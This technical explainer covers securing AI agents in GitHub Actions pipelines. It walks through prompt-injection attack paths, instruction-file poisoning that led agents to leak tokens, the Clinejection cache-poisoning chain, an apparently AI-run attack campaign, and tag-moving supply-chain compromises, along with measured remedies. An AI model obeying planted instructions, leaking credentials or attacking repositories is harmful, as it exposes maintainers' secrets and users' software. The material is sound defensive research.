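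An agent may also use a token from a GitHub App, a program with its own identity on GitHub. The token expires after an hour and carries the permissions an administrator approved when installing the app. Whoever requests the token can limit it to one repository or a few permissions, but they don't have to.

Suppose a maintainer gives an agent a classic personal access token (PAT) in a job whose `permissions` block sets `contents: read`. The agent can't push a commit with the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, but it can with the PAT, possibly to a different repository, and GitHub will record the PAT's owner as the person who pushed it. Someone who reads only the `permissions` block would miss this access and think the job was harmless.

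Maintainers often have practical reasons for using these stronger credentials. GitHub generally doesn't start new workflows automatically when a job uses the GITHUB_TOKEN to push a commit or open a pull request, to prevent workflows from triggering each other endlessly. An agent's pull request may then get no test results until a person steps in, and a PAT or an app token avoids the wait. Some tools also used to require a PAT. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot needed one until 2026, when GitHub enabled it to run in workflows with the GITHUB_TOKEN.

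Changing a workflow file requires a further permission. The `GITHUB_TOKEN` has no scope for workflow files, so even a job with `contents: write` can't push a change to `.github/workflows/`. A classic PAT needs the `workflow` scope, while a fine-grained PAT or an app needs write access to the "Workflows" permission. An agent inside a job therefore can't rewrite the workflow that restricts it, or add a new one, unless someone has given it a credential with this permission. Most agents in pipelines review code or sort issues, so few need it.

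The restriction protects only the files in one directory, but a pipeline's behaviour depends on many others. In the example, `npm test` runs whatever command `package.json` specifies. A credential with write access to the repository's contents is enough to change that command, and therefore what the pipeline does, without editing the workflow file.

A workflow can avoid giving the agent a strong credential by leaving changes to the repository to a separate job, much like the test and release jobs above. GitHub Agentic Workflows does this by default. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the agent runs with read-only access, and separate jobs, each with its own limited permissions, write the results to the repository. This doesn't protect workflows in which maintainers have given the agent write permissions directly,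 or custom jobs that they have added. The job that writes the results also acts on text that an outsider may have influenced, so it should accept only the few kinds of output that the task requires.

### How common broad access is

*Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows* (Koishybayev et al., 2022), the earliest large measurement of workflow permissions, reported that 99.8% of the workflows studied had read and write access to the repository when they should have had only read access. The figure dates from before the read-only default, when a workflow could write to the repository unless its author or an administrator restricted it, so it is little evidence of how common excessive access is now.

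More recent figures cover a wider set of faults. GitHub (2025) reported in April that its scanner CodeQL had found more than 800,000 potential vulnerabilities in workflow files during a trial of over 158,000 repositories, or about five per repository. The scanner checked for missing permissions blocks, but GitHub didn't publish a separate count of them. A warning also doesn't prove that there is an exploitable weakness, particularly when the block is missing from a repository that already has the restricted default.

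Datadog Security Labs found in 2026 that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow with a dangerous trigger or open to script injection (where a shell executes text from an outsider). Two in three had at least one vulnerability in a workflow or an action. Datadog sells a product that detects these faults. The share of individual workflows with a problem could be far lower than these figures, because a large organisation can have thousands of workflows and is counted if only one is faulty.

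None of these studies measured how many tokens have write access today. Researchers would need both each repository's default setting and its workflow files, and outsiders can't see the setting.

Attackers need only one weak workflow, and they have begun to automate the search. Datadog Security Labs describes a campaign called hackerbot-claw, in which an AI-powered attacker exploited untrusted input in GitHub Actions workflows. According to the security company StepSecurity, the attacker ran its own code in more than half of the repositories it targeted. Datadog was also a target and reports that its existing controls stopped the attack.

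### Who can start workflows and manage secrets

Maintainers of a few repositories can check every permissions block by hand, but an organisation with thousands needs rules that apply even when one workflow file is wrong. GitHub introduced such rules, called workflow execution protections, in June 2026 and made them generally available on 17 September (GitHub, 2026). Administrators set them for a repository, an organisation or an enterprise, and GitHub checks them before a run begins.

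GitHub so far has two kinds of rule for restricting workflow runs. Actor rules control who can start workflows, by name, repository role or type of program, and administrators can select Copilot as one of the programs. Event rules control which triggers GitHub accepts. Before these rules, anyone with write access could start a workflow. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* explains that GitHub used the workflow file in the commit that triggered the run. An attacker with access to the repository could therefore change the file and run the new version. Administrators can now let a contributor or an agent write code without letting them run the pipeline.

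The general release added rules for specific workflow files, according to *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026). A team can restrict its deployment workflow to a named group and leave the tests open to every contributor. This suits agents well, because they need test results to do their work but rarely need to deploy anything.

Administrators can first run the rules in evaluate mode, where GitHub lets workflows run but records what the rules would have blocked. This helps them find legitimate workflows that the rules would break. Smith notes that GitHub's documentation lists the mode as a feature of Enterprise Cloud, a paid plan, so smaller organisations may have to test their rules by enforcing them.

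In the Nx case, an event rule against `pull_request_target` would have blocked the first workflow. Letting only maintainers start the publishing workflow manually, which GitHub also suggests, might have blocked the second. But these rules control only who can start a run and how, and they don't limit the token's permissions once a run is allowed. They also depend on identity, and an agent that uses a developer's PAT has the developer's identity. To apply a stricter rule to an agent, an administrator has to give it its own account or app.

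In 2026, after attackers had used stolen credentials to push malicious workflows, GitHub also began holding suspicious runs in public repositories until someone approves them. This requires no configuration, but the protection depends on the approver checking what the workflow would do, not only who submitted it.

GitHub also plans to separate the management of secrets from write access. Currently, a person or program that can write code may also be able to add or replace the secrets that workflows use. The security roadmap that GitHub (2026) published in March would move this right from write access to administrators and a dedicated role, with a target of three to six months. GitHub's July summary of completed changes doesn't include the separation, so it had not arrived by then.

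The same roadmap describes scoped secrets, which a maintainer could tie to a particular branch or workflow so that a modified workflow would not receive them. Narrowing the GITHUB_TOKEN doesn't provide this protection, because a job with no write permissions can still leak any secret that GitHub passes to it. GitHub aimed for a preview within three to six months and a full release at six, but its July summary doesn't mention scoped secrets either.

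Most of these controls protect only the projects that turn them on. LeMagIT's *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) argues that GitHub's strategy will work only if the whole ecosystem agrees to use the tools. The default block on `pull_request_target` depends less on such agreement, since it applies to public repositories unless their maintainers opt out. GitHub has not made a similar change to token permissions, which would make tokens read-only in older organisations and repositories unless their owners opted out.

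## How can an agent in a pipeline be led to expose secrets?

An agent can leak a secret when it reads text that an outsider wrote, can reach a credential, and has a way to send data out. Isbarov and colleagues call this combination the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, but an agent that serves the public usually needs some of each. For example, an agent that reviews strangers' pull requests has to read them, needs a credential for the service that runs its model, and has to post its review somewhere. In a public repository anyone can read that review, so the agent can leak a key in an ordinary comment.

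### Two paths from an issue's text to the workflow's powers

Wang and colleagues distinguish two paths an attack can take. Both exist in the issue-labelling workflow from OpenAI's Codex repository, where one job puts a new issue into the agent's prompt and a second job applies the labels the agent returns.

On the prompt-to-agent path, the attacker tries to use the agent's own tools. If the agent mistakes part of the issue for an instruction, it may run a command, read a file or post a comment for the attacker, with whatever access the job has.

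On the prompt-to-script path, the agent needs no tools. The first job passes the agent's reply to the second, where a script reads the labels and applies them with its own token. Anyone who influences the reply can therefore affect what the script does. In this workflow, they can do little more than cause a wrong label, because the script takes only the labels from the agent and gets the issue number from GitHub.

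Two official examples had weaker safeguards. One was Google's sample workflow for sorting issues with Gemini, which checked the labels but took the issue number from the model's reply. The text of one issue could therefore change the labels on another. More than 100 other workflows had adopted this sample or a close variant before Google fixed it.

GitHub's own template for summarising new issues had a worse fault. Its script put the model's reply directly inside a shell command, as the Nx workflow had done with pull request titles, so a stray quotation mark in the reply could make the shell treat the rest as a command. A model that could only write text could therefore trigger commands on the runner, in a step that held a token. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026 by passing the reply in a variable, but Wang and colleagues still found 93 workflows with the old version.

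### What a search of 13,392 workflows found

To find such flaws in bulk, Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a tool that marks untrusted data as tainted and traces it through a workflow without running the workflow. The method requires defining where taint starts, where it does harm and what stops it.

| Part | What counts | In the labelling workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Source | text an outsider controls, such as an issue, a comment or a branch name | the issue's title and text |
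| Sink | an agent's prompt, or a later command that changes something | the prompt, and the command that applies labels |
| Guard | a check that keeps outsiders from starting the agent | none, because the workflow let every user start it |

TaintAWI reports a flaw when taint can travel from a source to a sink without passing an effective guard. Nobody can trace which words of a prompt affected which words of the model's reply, so the tool assumes that a tainted prompt taints the whole reply. When the researchers switched this assumption off, the tool found only 103 of the flaws they eventually confirmed.

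They also had to know which of an action's inputs end up in a prompt. Of the 1,033 actions they examined, 453 accept a prompt, 371 pass the model's reply to later steps, and only 21 offer any control over who can call them. A language model sorted the actions and agreed with human reviewers on 95.9% of the details in a sample of 100.

Of the 13,392 workflows, 881 had a path from a source to a sink. Guards blocked 362 of these, leaving 519 reports. The researchers checked every report by hand and confirmed 496 as exploitable, of which 343 were previously unknown. By the time they wrote, they had received 26 responses from maintainers, who had accepted or fixed 24 of the flaws.

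"Confirmed" here means that the researchers judged the path to be open to an outsider. They didn't attack the projects, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model would obey an attacker or how many secrets are exposed. A leak is most plausible in the 307 of 496 cases where the attacker could influence a shell or a tool. Some of the other cases allow only changes such as a new label or comment.

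The flaws were concentrated in workflows using GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the reply. It accounted for 393 of the flaws but appeared in only 795 of the workflows, so about half of the workflows using it were vulnerable. Anthropic's action appeared in 5,212 workflows and accounted for 13 flaws. Copies of GitHub's faulty template explain part of the difference, but defaults probably explain more, because `ai-inference` has no equivalent of the write-access check in Anthropic's action.

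### Running the attacks on real workflows

Whether an open path leads to a leak depends on the model, the agent's tools and what is on the runner. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test these together. It creates a temporary public repository, installs a real workflow, opens a malicious pull request or issue, and lets GitHub run the workflow. It then checks through GitHub's interface whether, for example, a token has appeared in a comment, and deletes the repository.

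Researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Of the 23 combinations where the attack suited the workflow, 15 succeeded with at least one model. Attempts to steal credentials succeeded in five of ten combinations. In another attack, Cline's agent listed the owner's private repositories in a public reply.

The researchers ran each attack five times, and on GitHub all five runs of each attack had the same outcome. Five runs is so few that, by their own calculation, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. They also gave Google's workflow the riskier `pull_request_target` trigger so that it could access secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning.

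Most of the successful thefts began when a coding agent loaded an instruction file that a stranger had added or changed in a pull request. Coding agents look in the repository for files such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or `GEMINI.md`, where maintainers describe how the project works. When a workflow checks out a pull request for review, it fetches the pull request's version of these files. The agent then treats them as the project's own guidance before it has reviewed the changes or anyone has merged them.

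Isbarov and colleagues asked three Gemini models to reveal the key for Google's model service. With all three models, the request failed every time when it was in the pull request's description and succeeded every time when it was in the instruction file `GEMINI.md`. Of the nine models in this comparison, three followed at least one attack placed in a pull request or issue, while seven followed attacks from an instruction file. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed every instruction-file attack. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

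The second cause was the token that `actions/checkout` stores in a file on the runner by default. The token is encoded but not encrypted, so an agent that can read files can read it. A stolen token matters most when the workflow's trigger allows it write access.

The instruction-file problem isn't limited to GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues tried two of the Claude attacks on GitLab and on an agent on Hugging Face, and both worked in all five runs on each platform. On Hugging Face, the token theft also worked from the pull request's description, which had failed on GitHub and GitLab. The researchers suspect, but didn't verify, that the Hugging Face agent gives the description and the instruction file equal trust.

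### Why simulators missed most of the real failures

Researchers often test prompt injection in a simulator, which intercepts the agent's commands and returns made-up results. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with real runs on 69 channels, each a combination of one attack, one model and one task. In the real runs, 14 of the channels succeeded. AgentDojo predicted four of those successes, and the other two simulators, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, predicted none.

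The simulated runner had no credential file, so when an agent obeyed the attacker and looked for the token, the simulator returned nothing and recorded a failed attack. AgentDojo also predicted eight successes that didn't happen, because it lacked the sandbox and network limits that stopped those attacks in practice. InjecAgent's and ToolEmu's predictions were correct more often overall than AgentDojo's, but only because they predicted failure every time and most of the attacks failed.

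The comparison was designed to be difficult for the simulators. Six of the ten underlying tasks depended on things that exist only on a real runner, and the simulators were not built for pipelines. A simulator with a realistic runner would do better.

Testing suspected attacks in real workflow runs also reveals false alarms. A language model suggested an attack in which text in a test's error log would lead an agent to move a release tag. The attack worked in all five attempts from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's fork, the agent never started because GitHub omitted data that the workflow required.

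### Clinejection

In December 2025 the makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue, and the issue's title went into the prompt. The agent could run shell commands. The maintainers had limited the job's token to reading code and writing to issues, but the workflow shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which held the publishing credentials.

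Adnan Khan, who had demonstrated cache attacks in 2024, found the flaw and described the full attack chain in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). An attacker who got the agent to run their code could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then store altered ones under the same names. The nightly workflow would restore the altered entries and run the attacker's code with access to its credentials, which could also publish the production versions. When Khan tried the first step in a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction every time.

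Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no answer, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), someone used the surviving token on 17 February to publish a version of its command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project. They could have used the same token to publish malware. Cline took about eight hours to replace the release.

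The Hacker News (2026) reported that the intruder had used exactly the chain Khan described, but Khan said it was unclear whether the intruder had started with the issue-sorting agent. He called the agent the most obvious way in and found signs of a poisoned cache in failed nightly runs from around the start of February.

### hackerbot-claw

The hackerbot-claw campaign followed later in February. The GitHub account behind it described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, lists seven targets and says in one passage that the attacker ran code on at least four of them, but in another on at least six. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, confirms three and says a person may have been partly in control. BoostSecurity (2026), in *MegaGame10418*, reports that the campaign lasted about 37 hours, on 27 and 28 February.

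The worst damage was to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. A `pull_request_target` workflow ran code from the attacker's pull request in a job that had access to a personal access token. The attacker used the token to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious extension for code editors.

Neither that attack nor the other successful attacks required the victim to use an agent. The others relied on workflows that ran a stranger's code or put a stranger's text into a shell command. In *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory for the Open Source Security Foundation, Robinson (2026) therefore blames weak repository settings.

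The one attack aimed at an agent failed. In the repository `ambient-code/platform`, the attacker replaced `CLAUDE.md` with instructions to alter the project's front page and post a false approval. The workflow loaded the file, as in GitInject, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the instructions as an attack and warned the maintainers. A second, subtler version also failed. The maintainers had also restricted the agent to a few commands for viewing and commenting, so it couldn't have pushed a change even if it had followed the instructions.

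### Why telling the agent to ignore injections is not a boundary

Many maintainers add a warning to the prompt that tells the agent to ignore any instructions in an issue. Wang and colleagues don't count such a warning as a guard. The model receives the warning and the attacker's words in the same stream of text, and the attacker can write text designed to influence which one the model follows. The problem is worse when the attacker's words are in an instruction file, because the agent's software has already presented them as the project's own rules.

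Models refuse many attacks, including at least one by hackerbot-claw, and they are getting better at it. But a maintainer can't tell in advance which wording will succeed, and attackers can try again with almost no effort. hackerbot-claw succeeded against `awesome-go`, a popular list of Go software, on its fifth attempt. No agent was defending that repository, but the same persistence would work against a model that refuses only most of the time.

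Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's words out of the maintainers' instructions, which may help the model tell the two apart. The agent still reads the stranger's words, so the job needs limits that don't depend on the model's judgement.

### What GitInject's tests say about the remedies

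Isbarov and colleagues tested several such limits against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. Four of these attacks steal credentials, four trick the reviewer into missing a security flaw, and one runs up the owner's bill. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to see how each limit affected normal work.

| Remedy | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Credential thefts that still worked (of 4) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
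|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Checkout leaves no token on disk | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Agent's tools restricted | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Markdown files removed before the agent starts | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Only trusted authors can start the agent | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Agent can comment but not merge | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Token, tool and Markdown remedies together | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The same three plus trusted authors | 0 | 0 | 3 |

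Adding the line `persist-credentials: false` to the checkout step keeps the token off the disk, and it had no downside in these tests. Any workflow that doesn't need Git credentials after the checkout should include it, with or without an agent. The setting didn't protect the Gemini key, which the agent's software held in memory.

Restricting the agent's tools stopped all four thefts, but the agent could no longer do one review task that needed a shell. Removing Markdown files blocks malicious instruction files but also keeps the agent from reviewing documentation. This defense may also stop working, because some agents now load instructions or tools from other file types, which the researchers didn't test.

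Removing the agent's permission to merge had no effect on theft because the stolen credentials were leaked through a comment. The zeros in the table mean only that these attacks failed. An attacker who knew about a remedy might find a way around it.

### Controlling who can start the agent

A caller gate lets only certain people, such as those with write access, start the agent. It stops an outsider from opening an issue and having the agent act on it immediately, but it also means that outside contributors get no automatic review. A single permissive setting removes this protection. Cline's workflow and the one in `ambient-code/platform` both used an action with a built-in gate, and the maintainers of both had opened it to everyone.

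Gates work best when the action supplies them. Wang and colleagues found a path for untrusted text in 881 workflows. The action supplied an effective gate in 335 of these, while maintainers had written one into the workflow in only 56.

A gate checks who started the run, but someone else may have written the text the agent reads. When an agent runs every night and reads all the open issues, the gate has no outside caller to block, yet the agent still reads what strangers wrote. The gate also allows the run when a trusted maintainer asks an agent to look at a stranger's issue.

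GitHub can hold a workflow from an outside contributor until a maintainer approves it. If the maintainer refuses, the agent never starts, so no attack can work. But as Isbarov and colleagues point out, once the maintainer approves, the agent has the same access and reads the same text as it would without the approval step. The maintainer therefore has to read the description and any instruction files as well as the code. Requiring approval also means giving up fully automatic review, which may have been the project's reason for using an agent.

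### Keeping the agent away from credentials

If the agent runs in a read-only job and a separate job makes the changes, as in GitHub Agentic Workflows, an attacker who takes over the agent can steal little except the key for the model service. This split makes the workflow more complicated. It also isn't enough by itself, since the labelling example already has two jobs and its prompt-to-script path leads directly from one job to the other.

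For narrow tasks, a script can check the agent's reply strictly. If the script accepts only labels from a fixed list, an attacker can cause a wrong label but can't run a command or leak a key through the label. The script has to check every value it uses, including values like the issue number that Google left unchecked. A summary or a code review is much harder to validate, because a useful reply can contain almost any text.

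Short-lived identity tokens replace the stored publishing key. Under the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard, GitHub gives the publishing job a signed token that identifies its repository and workflow. If the package registry supports this method, as npm does, it checks the token and lets the job publish, so there is no long-lived token for an attacker to steal and use later. Cline switched its npm releases to OIDC after the attack. If it had switched earlier, nobody could have published with a forgotten token eight days after the clean-up.

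This doesn't help if the attacker's code runs inside the publishing job, because that job is allowed to publish. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* describes a release that had a genuine record of its origin even though an attacker had poisoned the build. The record correctly named the workflow, but the tampering had happened inside it. GitHub reports that since May 2026, npm has also been able to hold a new version until a person approves it with a second login factor. This safeguard is optional, and releases that use it are no longer fully automatic.

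Secret scoping limits which jobs receive a credential. Maintainers can already pass a secret to a single step, as in the first example workflow, but a hostile earlier step on the same runner may still obtain it. GitHub's planned scoped secrets would tie each credential to particular workflows or branches, though maintainers would have to set and update these restrictions.

That would have blocked an attacker who added a new workflow to steal Cline's tokens. It probably wouldn't have stopped the chain Khan described, in which the genuine nightly workflow, running on the right branch, restored poisoned files and then received its usual secrets. It also matters what each credential can do. Cline's nightly tokens could publish production releases because the extension marketplaces tied them to the publisher and npm tied them to the package. Khan recommended a separate package name and publishing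 account for nightly builds, so that a stolen nightly token could publish only those builds.

### Limiting the cache and outgoing traffic

The read-only cache that GitHub introduced in June 2026 closes the route that Khan described. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), the rule applies when someone other than a collaborator can trigger a workflow that uses the default branch's cache, so it covers an agent that starts when a stranger opens an issue. The change causes little disruption. A few projects need a separate, trusted workflow to fill the cache, and until they add one, affected jobs still run but don't save to it.

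However, the rule depends on the trigger, and scheduled workflows keep full access. An agent that reads strangers' issues every night can therefore still write to the cache that a release workflow may use. Scheduled agents are common, so maintainers should restrict them with the newer `cache-mode` setting. A release workflow can also skip the cache, as Cline's now do. Builds then take a little longer but no longer depend on files that another workflow stored.

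Outbound network rules limit where a runner can send data. GitHub's own runners have traditionally allowed connections to anywhere. In March 2026 GitHub announced a firewall that would sit outside the virtual machine, where even an attacker with full control of the runner couldn't change it. By July it was in a technical preview that recorded traffic but didn't yet block it. Other companies, including StepSecurity, where Sharma works, sell tools that block traffic. Outbound rules would have interrupted most of hackerbot-claw's attacks, which downloaded their code from an outside server. Maintainers have to keep a list of permitted destinations, and a job fails if it needs a legitimate destination that isn't on the list.

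An agent can leak secrets through GitHub itself, because a pipeline on GitHub must be able to reach it. In GitInject's live tests, network limits stopped an attempt to send data to an outside server, but other attacks put the token in a review comment. A network rule that allows the agent to post its review also allows that comment.

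## Why does a version tag not fix what code runs, and what does pinning change?

An agent is often one of several outside programs in a job, and every `uses:` line adds another. When that line ends in a version tag, as in `actions/checkout@v4`, the action's owners can change the code it runs at any time.

Each time a job starts, GitHub looks up which commit the tag points to, and the runner downloads that commit's code before the first step. When an action's maintainers release version 4.2.2, they usually move `v4` to the new commit, and every workflow that refers to `v4` gets the new code on its next run. An attacker who can write to the action's repository can move the tag in the same way. Nothing changes in the repositories that use the action, so no pull request appears there for anyone to review.

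A more exact tag, such as `v4.1.7`, gives little extra protection because Git still allows it to be moved, though honest maintainers rarely do this. A full commit hash protects better because any change to the code changes the hash. To substitute other code under the same hash, an attacker would need a collision, meaning different contents that produce the same hash. GitHub makes this point in the documentation for its scanner CodeQL, which warns about third-party actions that aren't pinned to a hash.

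| Reference | When the code behind it normally changes | Can an attacker with write access change it? |
|---|---|---|
| `@main` | with every commit to the branch | yes |
| `@v4` | with every release in the 4 series | yes |
| `@v4.1.7` | never | yes |
| full commit hash | never | no |

*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) examined 382 workflows from Java, C++ and Python projects and found that only 6.3% had at least one action pinned to a hash. The share was 15.8% for Java and 2.7% for Python.

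### The tj-actions compromise of March 2025

The attack on `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that lists the files a change affects, began more than three months earlier in an unrelated project. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces it to SpotBugs, a tool that finds bugs in Java code. In November 2024, a SpotBugs maintainer who was having trouble with a workflow gave it their personal access token. The workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger. Eight days later, the attacker opened a pull request that altered a build script, and the workflow ran the script, giving the attacker the token.

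They seem to have left it unused until 11 March 2025, when they used it to invite a throwaway account into SpotBugs' main repository. Two minutes later that account pushed a branch containing a new workflow, then deleted the branch within a second. The workflow still ran and collected the repository's secrets, including the token of another maintainer who also worked on `reviewdog`, a family of actions for automated code review.

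The attacker used this second token to move the `v1` tag of `reviewdog/action-setup` to a malicious commit, where it stayed from 18:42 to 20:31 UTC. `tj-actions/changed-files` checked its own code with a workflow that called another action, `tj-actions/eslint-changed-files`, which called `reviewdog/action-setup`. The malicious code ran in that workflow and stole a token that could write to `tj-actions/changed-files`.

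The attacker first targeted Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company. Its open-source project `agentkit` had started using `tj-actions/changed-files@v39` on 7 March. At 15:10 UTC on 14 March, the project's workflow ran a version of the action written to attack that project. The workflow had `write-all` permissions, so the token it leaked could write to the repository. A Coinbase maintainer removed the workflow at 16:37 after a warning from a researcher, and the company told Unit 42 that the attack had done no damage.

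At 16:57 the attacker extended the attack to the action's other users. Esler (2025), on a security mailing list, reported that all 361 of the action's version tags now pointed to one malicious commit, so workflows that named an exact release were as exposed as those that named `v45`. The commit carried the name of Renovate, a program that many projects use for routine updates. Moving the tags also left few traces, because GitHub's audit log doesn't record tag changes for organisations on the free plan.

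The malicious code searched the runner's memory for secrets and printed them, encoded, in the run's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. StepSecurity discovered the attack when its monitoring tool detected a runner contacting an unexpected address. *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025) reports that GitHub took the action down at 14:00 UTC on 15 March, about 21 hours after the attacker had moved the tags, and restored a clean copy eight hours later.

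### From 23,000 users to a few hundred leaks

More than 23,000 repositories used the action, but far fewer leaked anything. The security companies Endor Labs and GitGuardian tried to count the leaks by looking for runs during the attack. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* gives Endor Labs' results, and GitGuardian published its own.

| | Endor Labs | GitGuardian |
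|---|---|---|
| Referred to the action | 5,416 repositories | about 14,000 repositories |
| Ran it around the time of the attack | 614 repositories | 1,104 workflows |
| Showed a leak or other sign of exploitation | 218 repositories | 276 workflows |

The totals differ because the companies searched differently and counted different things, but both fall steeply at each step. Most projects didn't run the action during those 21 hours. Some ran it shortly before the tags moved, and others had pinned it. Fares and colleagues' figure of tens of thousands of compromised workflows therefore seems to better describe how many were exposed to the attack than how many lost a secret.

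GitGuardian counted 603 leaked secrets, of which 466 were temporary GitHub tokens, useless to an attacker who finds them in a log after the job has ended. The rest included cloud keys and personal access tokens. Only 1% of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them, which suggests that maintainers had reacted quickly, as the US government's cybersecurity agency had urged (CISA, 2025). These figures may be somewhat low because GitGuardian could read only public logs, and maintainers had already deleted the logs of 256 runs.

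The attacker's method partly explains the modest result. Printing secrets in thousands of separate logs is a slow way to collect them, and GitGuardian takes this as a hint that the attacker wanted one particular victim. Unit 42 couldn't explain why someone who had worked stealthily for months would end with such a conspicuous step. The attack could have reached much further. Unit 42 mapped the actions that depended on `reviewdog/action-setup`, directly or through other actions, and found about 160,000 dependent repositories at the outermost level alone.

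### trivy-action, a year later

After the hackerbot-claw attack on Trivy in February 2026, Aqua Security replaced its credentials but missed some. According to GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), a vulnerability database's copy of the official advisory, the company didn't revoke the old credentials all at once. A token that still worked could have let the attacker read the new ones as they were issued.

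On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, an attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, which runs the Trivy scanner in a workflow. They also moved all seven tags of `setup-trivy`, which installs the scanner, and released a malicious version of Trivy. The `trivy-action` tags remained malicious for about 12 hours, the `setup-trivy` tags for four and the Trivy release for three. Microsoft (2026) links the campaign to a group called TeamPCP and reports that it later spread to other projects, including the Bitwarden password manager's command-line version.

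The malicious code ran before the genuine scan, so users still saw the output they expected. The code encrypted the data it stole and sent it to a server whose domain name was a misspelling of Aqua's. If that failed and the job had a suitable personal access token, the code uploaded the data to a new public repository in the victim's account. Researchers therefore can't measure the damage by reading public logs, which is how they measured it for tj-actions.

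The attacker also made the moved tags look old by copying each original commit's author, date and message into the malicious one. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the malicious commits lacked the GitHub signature the originals had, and that a commit dated 2021 might have a parent commit from March 2026. A maintainer would have had to look for these signs of forgery, and a workflow that refers to a tag doesn't check for them.

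One tag, 0.35.0, was not moved. The advisory attributes this to immutable releases, a GitHub feature meant to lock a release's tag once it is public. Aqua Security gives the same explanation in one place but notes elsewhere that 0.35.0 already pointed to the commit the attacker was using as a template, so moving it would have achieved little and might have drawn attention. It also warns that GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags, possibly because the attacker had published immutable releases after moving them. The feature may well have helped, but this case doesn't prove it, and the badge doesn't show whether the locked code is safe.

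During the clean-up, Aqua couldn't reuse the names of the compromised tags because GitHub treated those tags as immutable. Aqua instead published replacements with a `v` in front, so projects that wanted to stay on an older version had to edit their workflows.

### A worked example: forty runs a day

Suppose a pipeline runs 40 times a day at even intervals, and an attacker controls a tag for one of its actions for 20 hours, about as long as in the tj-actions case. A workflow that refers to the action by that tag runs the malicious code about 33 times (40 × 20/24). Runs cluster in working hours, so the actual number could be close to 40 on a weekday and close to zero on a Sunday, but a single run is enough to leak a secret.

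A workflow pinned to an earlier, clean commit never runs the malicious code. This is also true if an update tool keeps the pin current, provided the tool ignores versions less than three days old, because the tag is clean again more than two days before the tool would consider the malicious version.

| Reference | Malicious runs | Delay before a genuine fix arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | about 33 | none |
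| Hash, updated by hand | 0 | until someone updates it |
| Hash, updated automatically after three days | 0 | at least three days, or 120 runs |

Without the wait, automatic updates can be worse than a tag. If the tool checks for updates five hours into the attack and someone merges its pull request at once, the workflow runs the malicious code 25 times in the remaining 15 hours. The malicious hash then stays in the file even after the action's owners repair the tag, so the workflow keeps requesting that commit until someone edits the line or GitHub removes the commit.

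van Kemenade (2026), in *Lock your GitHub Actions*, a guide by a Python developer, recommends such waiting periods, which programmers call cooldowns. Three days would have covered all the periods above, from under two hours for `reviewdog` to 21 for tj-actions. But waiting works only if someone discovers the attack in time. The `reviewdog` compromise happened on 11 March, and Adnan Khan publicly pointed to it on 16 March. Had the attacker left that tag in place and stayed quiet, a three-day wait might have ended before anyone noticed.

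The tool must also measure a commit's age from when the tag began to point to it. If it went by the date on the commit, it would treat the forged Trivy commits as years old and could offer them immediately.

### What pinning leaves open

A hash fixes the code of one action, but that action may call others by tag. When `reviewdog/action-setup` was compromised, so were five other `reviewdog` actions that called it. GCVE's *Multiple Reviewdog actions were compromised during a specific time period* (2025) warns that these were affected "regardless of version or pinning method". Similarly, `trivy-action` called `setup-trivy` by tag until April 2025. Users who had pinned `trivy-action` to a commit from before then got a clean copy of it, but that copy could fetch the malicious `setup-trivy`, so they were less safe than users with a recent pin.

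A pinned action can still download other software whose version isn't fixed. One of Trivy's options makes the action fetch the latest version of the scanner, so a pinned action with that option set would have fetched the malicious version during the three hours when it was the latest. Other actions load a container image (a packaged program with everything it needs to run) by a tag such as `latest`, or install libraries without fixing their versions.

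Palo Alto Networks' *Unpinnable Actions* (2023) found that such "unpinnable" actions made up 32% of the 1,000 most-starred actions on GitHub's marketplace. Among 2,000 popular open-source projects that pinned actions, 67% had pinned at least one of this kind. These figures are three years old, and at least one action, Trivy, has since fixed the fault. The tool used to collect them read only configuration files, so it would have missed downloads in an action's program code.

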